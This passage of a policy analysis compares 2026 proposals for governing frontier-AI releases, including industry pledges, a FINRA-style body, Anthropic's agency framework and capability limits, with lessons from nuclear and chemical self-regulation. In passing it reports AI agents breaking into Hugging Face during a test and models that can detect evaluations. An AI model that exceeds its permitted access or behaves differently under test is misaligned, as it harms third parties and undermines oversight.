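Responsible Care shows why breaches have to be visible. Researchers could not have discovered that it wasn't working without a federal law that already made every large plant report its emissions, and King and Lenox thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no such database. The reports that state laws require will help, but they mostly cover serious incidents, and a developer can test a model badly for years without causing one. Breaches are also harder to identify in AI, because nuclear inspectors can count emergency shutdowns and measure radiation, while AI evaluators have to interpret ambiguous tests that models can sometimes detect. Outside contractors, like the General Electric engineers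 at Peach Bottom, could be a cheaper source of information because they often see what goes on inside a company, but a law that protects only a developer's employees might not cover them.

No AI industry body can stop a company from selling a model. INPO shows that an association doesn't need that power if companies can't get insurance without belonging to it, but insurers know far more about reactors than about frontier models. Antitrust law is another obstacle, and it was one reason the chemical association could do so little to punish its members. FINRA is in a stronger position because Congress created the system of securities self-regulation and the SEC supervises it. In 1975, the Supreme Court held that this made some restrictions within the system exempt from antitrust law. The White House accord doesn't give AI companies such an exemption.

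The regulator may matter most, because it can make up for weakness elsewhere. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and Peach Bottom's managers resisted pressure from their peers for more than two years until the NRC closed the plant. Electric utilities had no such regulator for toxic coal ash. After political opposition blocked federal and state rules, the industry relied on a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of the waste.

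Self-regulation can fail even when a government agency is nominally in charge. In 2004 the SEC let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary scheme. Banks such as Bear Stearns failed to prepare for a fall in house prices, and in 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the scheme, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines which US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act followed through on a commitment to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators kept both them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and also when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor records, which most needed to change, were significantly less likely to follow through.

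Surveillance and threats can have different effects because a company that expects inspectors has a continuing reason to do the work, while one that signs to escape a particular punishment has achieved its aim once the threat is gone. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement. Air pollution is easier to monitor than AI development, so the results may not carry over exactly.

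If they do carry over, the US government's conduct in June was close to the opposite of what works. It had no regular inspections backed by law, and it obtained Anthropic's new commitments while keeping the company's best models off the market. Peach Bottom's operator received written warnings, based on standards it already knew, for more than two years before the NRC closed the plant. Anthropic received its order on the same day that Amazon's chief executive took his company's findings to the White House.

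## Who would write and enforce release rules under the main proposals?

In June and July 2026, as the US government improvised its first interventions, the leading developers published plans for a more orderly system. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each issued one in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, added a personal proposal on 14 July. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI broadly agreed. All three wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before their public release, one national system instead of a patchwork of state laws, and a body that could limit access to a model it considered too dangerous.

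The proposals agree much less on the details. A working system must specify who writes the standard, who must join, who tests the models, who can stop a release and what the penalty is for a breach, and several of the proposals leave at least one of these unspecified. They also differ in how well they would handle a member that breaks the rules, a developer that never joined, and models that improve every few months.

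### Promises without an enforcer

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the White House accord of 29 September, had the advantage of being in place as soon as the companies signed it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI agreed to four points, which Duball describes as centred on independent audits and internal controls. Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and alignment (how reliably they do what their developers intend), to stop them from hacking into other systems, and to give the staff who oversee this enough authority. Outside assessors would examine the controls, and an independent committee of each company's board would review internal reports on them.

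Developers keep control of every release decision. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors, but he did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which can treat a broken public promise as deception. A company that advertises audits it hasn't had could therefore face legal consequences, but only for misleading its customers. The day after Trump's remarks, news broke that the commission was investigating two of the signatories.

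The board committee is probably the most useful part of the accord, because its members can find out that a promise has lapsed before the public does. But a company's own directors are poorly placed to reassure its rivals. In the two-company example, each developer held its model back only if it was confident that the other would too, and one company's internal report doesn't give the other that confidence.

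In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Wheeler had already argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, written for the Brookings Institution, that someone needs to make sure laboratories decide in the public interest. These positions are largely compatible. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was "a start", and a voluntary start imposes little burden and is easy to correct, but Wheeler's objection applies if nothing follows it.

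So far, another set of promises has followed. On 4 December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and others had agreed to ten principles for responsible development. King Charles III had invited them to talks at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the principles.

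### An industry body without a government

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted more than a pledge. In July the White House was considering a plan for an independent regulator modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the regulator would have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The effort to build a public-private body then stalled. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) adds that Zuckerberg and Nvidia head Jensen Huang had publicly opposed it. The White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

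On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to go ahead without government oversight. The companies tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, there was no public report of a launch.

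The Authority would set standards for outside testing before release and for reporting accidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should run tests itself. Some of them thought CAISI, the government's testing unit, lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models, according to 李. The working group discussed prominent candidates for the Authority's leadership, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and considered Beth Barnes, METR's founder, as a scientific adviser. The group had not formally approached all of them.

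The planners have not said what would happen to a member that broke the rules. The Authority could gain some influence by certifying auditors, if large customers or insurers came to require audits from them. The nuclear industry's institute worked in a similar way, but a federal regulator could close a plant that ignored the institute, and the Authority would have no such regulator behind it.

The Authority would have even less power over developers outside it. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though the Authority's standards might later apply to them if their models became capable enough. The plan also raises antitrust problems. The three founders were already defendants in the subscribers' lawsuit over a coordinated slowdown when The Information described the plan, and a release standard agreed by rivals without agency supervision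 would give plaintiffs something more concrete to challenge than public statements.

### Limits on capability

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed an agreement covering what developers build as well as how they test it. The Next Web reported that laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise those limits over time. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before exceeding a limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

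They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is another way of expressing the pretraining loss that Jakub Pachocki had published. If a model's average loss per token is *L*, in natural logarithms, its perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. For example, no developer could go below 3 until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

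Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's figures four days later and offered to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. A developer close to the limit could game the measure by leaving text resembling the test material out of its training data, which would make its model seem weaker than it was.

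The proposal still has an advantage over a promise to be careful, because rivals can compare numbers more easily than safety arguments. The comparison would require a common test text and someone other than the developer to run the test. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can calculate its perplexity without the developer's consent, so others could at least tell when a developer outside the agreement had passed the limit, though measuring this wouldn't make the developer stop. A joint ceiling on what participating companies may build also resembles the output restrictions that courts condemn most readily, unless a statute authorises it.

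### A FINRA for AI

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes supervised self-regulation through a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO). Industry would fund it, independent directors and company representatives would share its board, and a federal agency could veto its decisions. Google suggests the Commerce, Treasury or Energy department as the supervisor. The organisation could employ people with security clearances to work on hacking and weapons risks, and pay market salaries to avoid the government's usual difficulty in hiring.

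Any company with a frontier model would become a member of the organisation. Google accepts 10^26 training operations as the first criterion for a frontier model but wants a capability test to replace it promptly. Before releasing a materially new model, a member would attest that it had followed its own published safety framework and applied appropriate standards. Professional auditors would check once a year whether it had done so. Audits of the models' safety would begin only after the organisation had adopted technical standards.

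At first, a company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass its audit, and the Illinois law has the same weakness. Google's proposal would limit auditors to a predefined set of documents, let companies respond with a repair plan before a report became final, and keep the final reports confidential. These protections would encourage candour and keep security flaws from attackers, but they would also prevent customers and rivals from learning that a company had repeatedly needed the same repairs.

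It is unclear how binding the first stage would be. The paper describes FINRA and similar bodies as enforcing rules on their members, but Google's president of global affairs, Walker (2026), called the audits "voluntary" when announcing the paper. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, read the scheme as requiring certification by the company, not as letting the government block a release at its discretion.

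Hassabis went further than his employer. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body that would test models with federal agencies and national laboratories. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", developers could sell a frontier model in the United States only if it passed. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own secret ones, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

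Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, quickly endorsed the idea, and Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

The move from voluntary to compulsory review is the most important step in his plan and the least defined. Someone has to decide when the tests are good enough, and companies that want to avoid compulsory tests can always find fault with the voluntary ones. Developers also have valid criticisms of today's tests, so self-serving criticism is hard to recognise. A statute could set a date for the change or leave the decision to an official independent of the developers. Without such a statute, review could remain voluntary for years.

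### What a working version would need

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, considers enforcement the least developed part of all these plans. The plans broadly share a requirement that a model meet a standard before deployment, but they don't specify who checks or what happens when a developer disputes the result. In Thomas's design, a self-regulatory body's staff would audit developers from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and models used only inside a company would also have to pass safety tests. A developer could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervising agency, then to a federal court. The body would impose lighter sanctions such as extra testing, but only the agency could impose suspensions and large fines.

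Thomas also addresses the danger that the industry will write one set of rules that suits it and then stop. The proposal would let the supervisor request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. Existing supervisors each have only part of this power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electricity industry's body to propose a standard but can't punish an inadequate response, while the SEC can rewrite the rules of the bodies it oversees.

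A private board might also protect the rules from politics. Thomas argues that after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can dismiss the heads of supposedly independent agencies at will but could not dismiss the directors of a non-profit. This is a good reason to consider the model, but the protection is weaker than this suggests because the supervisor would still approve the rules and the budget and could veto new directors. Thomas would therefore limit the subjects on which the supervisor could edit rules and let courts review disputes. Courts may also object to giving a private body so much power, as one already has with FINRA.

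Funding creates another conflict of interest. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares companies that fund their own evaluators with the banks and other issuers that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The piece, co-written by former AI officials from the National Security Agency and NIST, calls for only neutral money to fund the work of defining "safe", while industry pays for shared testing equipment. Thomas would raise the whole budget through a charge on companies that provide computing power, which would spread the cost and dilute any single developer's influence. But the largest of those providers include Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI, so the influence would be less diluted than it seems.

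The Council on Foreign Relations paper raises a problem that FINRA never had. A body with early access to every frontier model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies, and its findings could themselves be state secrets. If the intelligence agencies ran it for that reason, allies and the public would find it harder to trust. The body would also need legally guaranteed access to the models, since developers now grant access one release at a time and can withhold it.

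### Power to block a release

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would put a government agency in charge. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test their models for risks from biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research, publish a risk report every six months, and report stolen weights within 15 days even if nobody had been hurt. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report and publish its own opinion, including any disagreement. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue.

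Amodei compares this with aviation, where aircraft must pass inspection before they fly, according to The Decoder. The framework is more tentative. It presents a range of options for the power to block models and allows lawmakers to begin with something lighter. In the option it describes in detail, the agency would review published reports and could act on four grounds: the developer had not produced the required reports; its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest; the evaluator had too little time or access; or the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, prohibit further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

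This is weaker than an aircraft certificate, because a developer could release a model first and deal with the agency afterwards. One suggested limit would let the agency act only on those four grounds, never on its own view of the risk, which would make the evaluator's conclusion very important. A company has little reason to report that its own model is too dangerous to sell, and a strong incentive to hire an evaluator who won't report it either. Anthropic proposes that the agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases, which seems essential for the scheme to work.

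Other limits respond to actions like the one the Commerce Department took in June. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and might need to go to court for each remedy, with temporary orders available in an emergency. This would be reasonably fast if the court could rule within days. Anthropic could also have argued in such a court that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable 5, so the company has a commercial interest in these limits as well as a principled one.

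Microsoft's 2023 blueprint is the strictest proposal from any large company. It called for a regulator to license powerful models before deployment and to license the data centres used to train them. Nadella's support for Hassabis's plan three years later suggests that Microsoft would now accept something lighter, at least at first.

OpenAI's plan relies on existing institutions. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) dates the company's federal blueprint to 2 June, the week Altman met congressional leaders. OpenAI wants the government to make CAISI its central testing body but, as Pielemeier and colleagues point out, does not say whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. Without that power, developers would be as free to ignore an unwelcome test result as they were under the 2024 agreements.

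The company also supports what it calls "reverse federalism", in which state laws lead towards a national standard. Every state would require a public safety framework, incident reports and independent audits, and the federal government would handle national security and highly technical review. The audit requirement goes beyond the laws of California and New York. This route is quick, because three states have already passed similar laws, and it doesn't depend on Congress. But a state that adopts these requirements can't stop a dangerous model from going on sale.

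Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, both say a federal law should displace state rules only if it is strong, and only on the subjects it covers. ARI accepts private evaluators but argues that no arrangement of them can replace the government's authority to act when the evaluators fail.

| Proposal | Who writes the standard | Who must join | Who tests | Who can stop a release | What a breach costs |
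|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment | Each company, within four shared points | Nobody; six have signed | The company and outside assessors | The company | Reputation; possibly a deception case |
| Standards Authority | The industry body | Not settled | Outside testers, perhaps the body too | Not settled | Not settled |
| Google's FARO | The body, subject to an agency's veto | Any frontier developer | The company; auditors check its procedures | No clear power to block | Not specified |
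| Hassabis's body | The body | Any developer whose model reaches its benchmarks | The body, with federal agencies | Nobody at first; later the body, in the US market | Later, exclusion from the US market |
| Anthropic's framework | Congress and an agency; each company writes its own safety framework | Developers above set sizes | The company and an independent evaluator | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Fines scaled to revenue; a bar on further releases |
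| OpenAI's plan | States, then Congress | Developers the laws cover | CAISI and independent auditors | Not addressed | Whatever each law sets |
| Microsoft's 2023 plan | A new regulator | Developers of powerful models | Outside testers | The regulator | Without a licence, no lawful release |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote one of Congress's own drafts, the Great American AI Act. The Frontier Act's broader definition of a reportable theft would involve officials early enough to act, but it concerns what a developer must report, not what it may release.

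The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A ban deals firmly with defection, because a company gains nothing by waiting for its rivals to show restraint first. But the systems to be banned are hard to define. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. That month Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Even the narrower ban might cover current work, since Anthropic had just told investors that it had met its own threshold for automated research.

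### The Hugging Face lawsuit

Courts can also hold a careless developer liable without a new regulator. During a safety test in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and code. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months earlier and the company had ignored them. The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow then filed a class action in San Francisco. They allege that the intrusion violated California's computer fraud law and argue, citing SB 53, that OpenAI can't use its agents' autonomy as a defense.

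The plaintiffs avoid the usual difficulties of identifying the model and blaming its developer for someone else's crime, because the agents belonged to OpenAI and were taking part in its own test. They still have to persuade the court that a fraud statute written with human intruders in mind covers what the agents did, and prove what losses resulted.

If they succeed, developers would bear a larger share of the harm they cause. In the earlier formula, raising that share from one twentieth to one half would cut the expected harm a developer accepts from twenty times its gain to two times its gain. The rule would apply to every developer within the court's jurisdiction, whether or not it had joined an industry body. But a judgment comes years after the event, and no developer could pay for a true catastrophe. Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal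 claims", which suggests that companies recognize the risk but don't know how to price it.

Some reformers would use that uncertainty to encourage developers to seek voluntary certification. Private bodies authorised by government would certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This protection would give companies a strong reason to join, but it would also weaken the courts' ability to act when a certifier had made a mistake. Anthropic's framework rejects this exchange and would not give developers immunity under state law for complying with federal rules.

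The intrusion also shows a limit of release rules in general, because it happened during a test and a rule that takes effect at public release would have come too late. Thomas's design and Anthropic's proposed risk reports both cover internal models. Microsoft's 2023 plan would involve the government earliest, by requiring developers to give notice of large training runs and to train in licensed data centres. Meta would involve officials during training.

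### Would a month's delay cost the United States its lead?

Zuckerberg set out Meta's position in an August essay, *The Future Is for Everyone*. He argued that slowing American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models get ahead, since technological leads may last only weeks. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he worried more about centralised control of AI than about any of the specific dangers others discuss. Under Meta's proposal, the government would receive partly trained models and technical staff from the company while training continued, instead of reviewing finished models. Cato Institute (2026) saw this as a more flexible process that would let officials protect vulnerable systems without delaying a launch.

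A month's delay matters less than the argument implies, at least for the pace of progress. The best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, or a little over one point every 30 days. The delay also doesn't accumulate if developers keep working during reviews. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and each one waits a month for review. Its models then appear in months 1, 5 and 9 instead of 0, 4 and 8, and later models are also only a month late. The government would have access during the review, so the country's defenders would not have to wait for the release to customers.

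The commercial cost of waiting is more serious. Rival models can appear within weeks of each other, and a company that loses the first month of sales to a foreign rival may have less to spend on its next model. If all American developers wait the same length of time, none gains on the others, but a Chinese developer might gain on them all. The objection is therefore much stronger against a long review of every model than against a short review of the few that advance dangerous abilities.

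Meta's alternative avoids the wait, and might have drawn officials' attention to risky testing before a launch. But a partly trained model may lack important abilities. Later training can add a great deal, as GPT-4o and o3 showed, so officials who had examined only the early version could underestimate the finished one. Meta's staff could warn them of such changes, but the government would then depend on the company's judgment again. Early access therefore works better as an addition to a final test than as a substitute.

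### Do the rules protect the companies that write them?

In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but asked who would draft them, who would have a say and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere competes with those laboratories and would gain from lighter rules, but the founders of the Standards Authority would also gain from rules that suited them, so self-interest doesn't show which side is right.

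Rules can unintentionally favour large companies, because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. Thomas estimates that a skilled AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. A compliance team of ten such engineers would cost a company earning $500 million 2% of its revenue, but one earning $10 billion only 0.1%. Proposals usually address this by applying rules only above a threshold. Hassabis would exempt all models below the frontier, including those of start-ups and universities, and Anthropic's framework exempts developers below its thresholds for revenue and research spending.

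Thresholds protect small companies only if someone neutral sets them. The planned Standards Authority would decide which models need evaluation, so its founders could set the threshold just above their own practice or just below a competitor's product. 李 reports industry worries that open-source developers in particular would struggle to take part. For this reason, Thomas would have the supervising agency set the threshold. He would also have members elect the industry's directors, so that the largest laboratories don't each hold a permanent seat.

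Independent directors are supposed to outvote the industry, but their margin can be slim. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, so the industry needs only two public governors on its side to win a vote. The Council on Foreign Relations paper warns of "composition drift", in which public directors' own conflicts of interest gradually move a board away from the public's priorities. Thomas's proposal to require both groups to approve each new independent director would produce directors the industry respects, but it would also give the industry a veto over the people meant to restrain it.

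An incumbent can also benefit from what a rule leaves out. An essay on Tech Policy Press argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem by reserving a special regulator for catastrophic dangers and leaving everyday uses of AI mostly to existing law. Google can correctly reply that a chatbot's advice to a teenager and a model's ability to attack a power grid call for different expertise. The criticism applies better to where the line between them is drawn, because a company with billions of users has a great deal at stake in that choice.

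The incumbents' proposals may still be sound. A rule can raise a rival's costs and still prevent a disaster, and the laboratories have knowledge that anyone writing the rules would need. The charge is strongest against the Standards Authority, which would have no neutral supervisor and no guaranteed place for outsiders. It is weaker against the agency Anthropic proposes, which would review the thresholds every year with advice from industry, academics and civil society.

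### Foreign and open models

An American company's promise does not bind developers in China, and ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* doubts that Chinese rivals would heed an American standards body. Hassabis's proposal to eventually make compliance a condition of selling in the US market is better than relying on persuasion, because it would cover foreign and open models too. But the government could not enforce that condition against a developer that publishes its model's weights instead of selling access, because there would be no sale to block.

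Thomas would therefore put the duty on American companies that use such models. Cloud providers could not offer a foreign model unless the industry body had certified it. The supervisor would keep a public register of open-weight models that had passed its tests, and companies could deploy only those. They would also have to attest that they had not retrained a model to weaken its safeguards. A company like DoorDash might have to wait for clearance or replace Chinese models it already relied on.

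Foreign developers would get no vote on the rules. Thomas points out that foreign companies list their shares on American exchanges under rules they didn't write, and that Congress would never let a Chinese firm examine the hacking ability of a model like Mythos. Excluding foreign developers makes sense for security, but it confirms part of Cohere's complaint, since the Canadian company would have no vote either.

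Thomas concedes that the scheme would govern businesses better than individuals, but argues that businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. This is plausible for risks from unreliable or insecure products, but less so for deliberate attacks, because a criminal can download the weights and has no reason to consult a register. Even a binding American law would fall short against such attacks, and only an agreement with other governments could do more. Google hopes that countries will recognise one another's approvals. Anthropic has suggested a treaty with China to slow the automation of AI research, similar to the SALT agreements that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. Inspectors could count missile silos, but nobody has yet agreed on what they would count in AI.

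### What could begin soonest

The proposals that deal best with defection by companies require legislation, so they would take the longest to start. Microsoft's licensing plan is still a proposal after three years. Hassabis's body could start on a voluntary basis without Congress, but it could not compel anyone to comply. A federal agency with the powers Anthropic describes would face the same stalemate in Congress that has stopped less demanding bills.

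It is less clear how the proposals would rank once the bodies were running. Tests go out of date every few months, and an agency that must consult the public before changing a rule would struggle to keep up. Hassabis's body could revise the tests quarterly. This speed is the best argument for supervised self-regulation over a conventional regulator. Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same freedom to hire experts and move quickly, but says it has never done so.

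He also suggests a way to start before there is a statute. Under the Defense Production Act, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers to form an early version of the body, which would protect them from antitrust liability. CAISI would approve the body's testing guidelines, and federal departments would buy AI only from companies that followed them. This would give the Standards Authority legal cover for cooperation and a penalty for staying out, which are what it most obviously lacks. The arrangement would not constrain a company that could do without government contracts, and a later president could end it as quickly as Trump ended Biden's order. It would also require the administration to grant the kind of antitrust protection it has so far dismissed.
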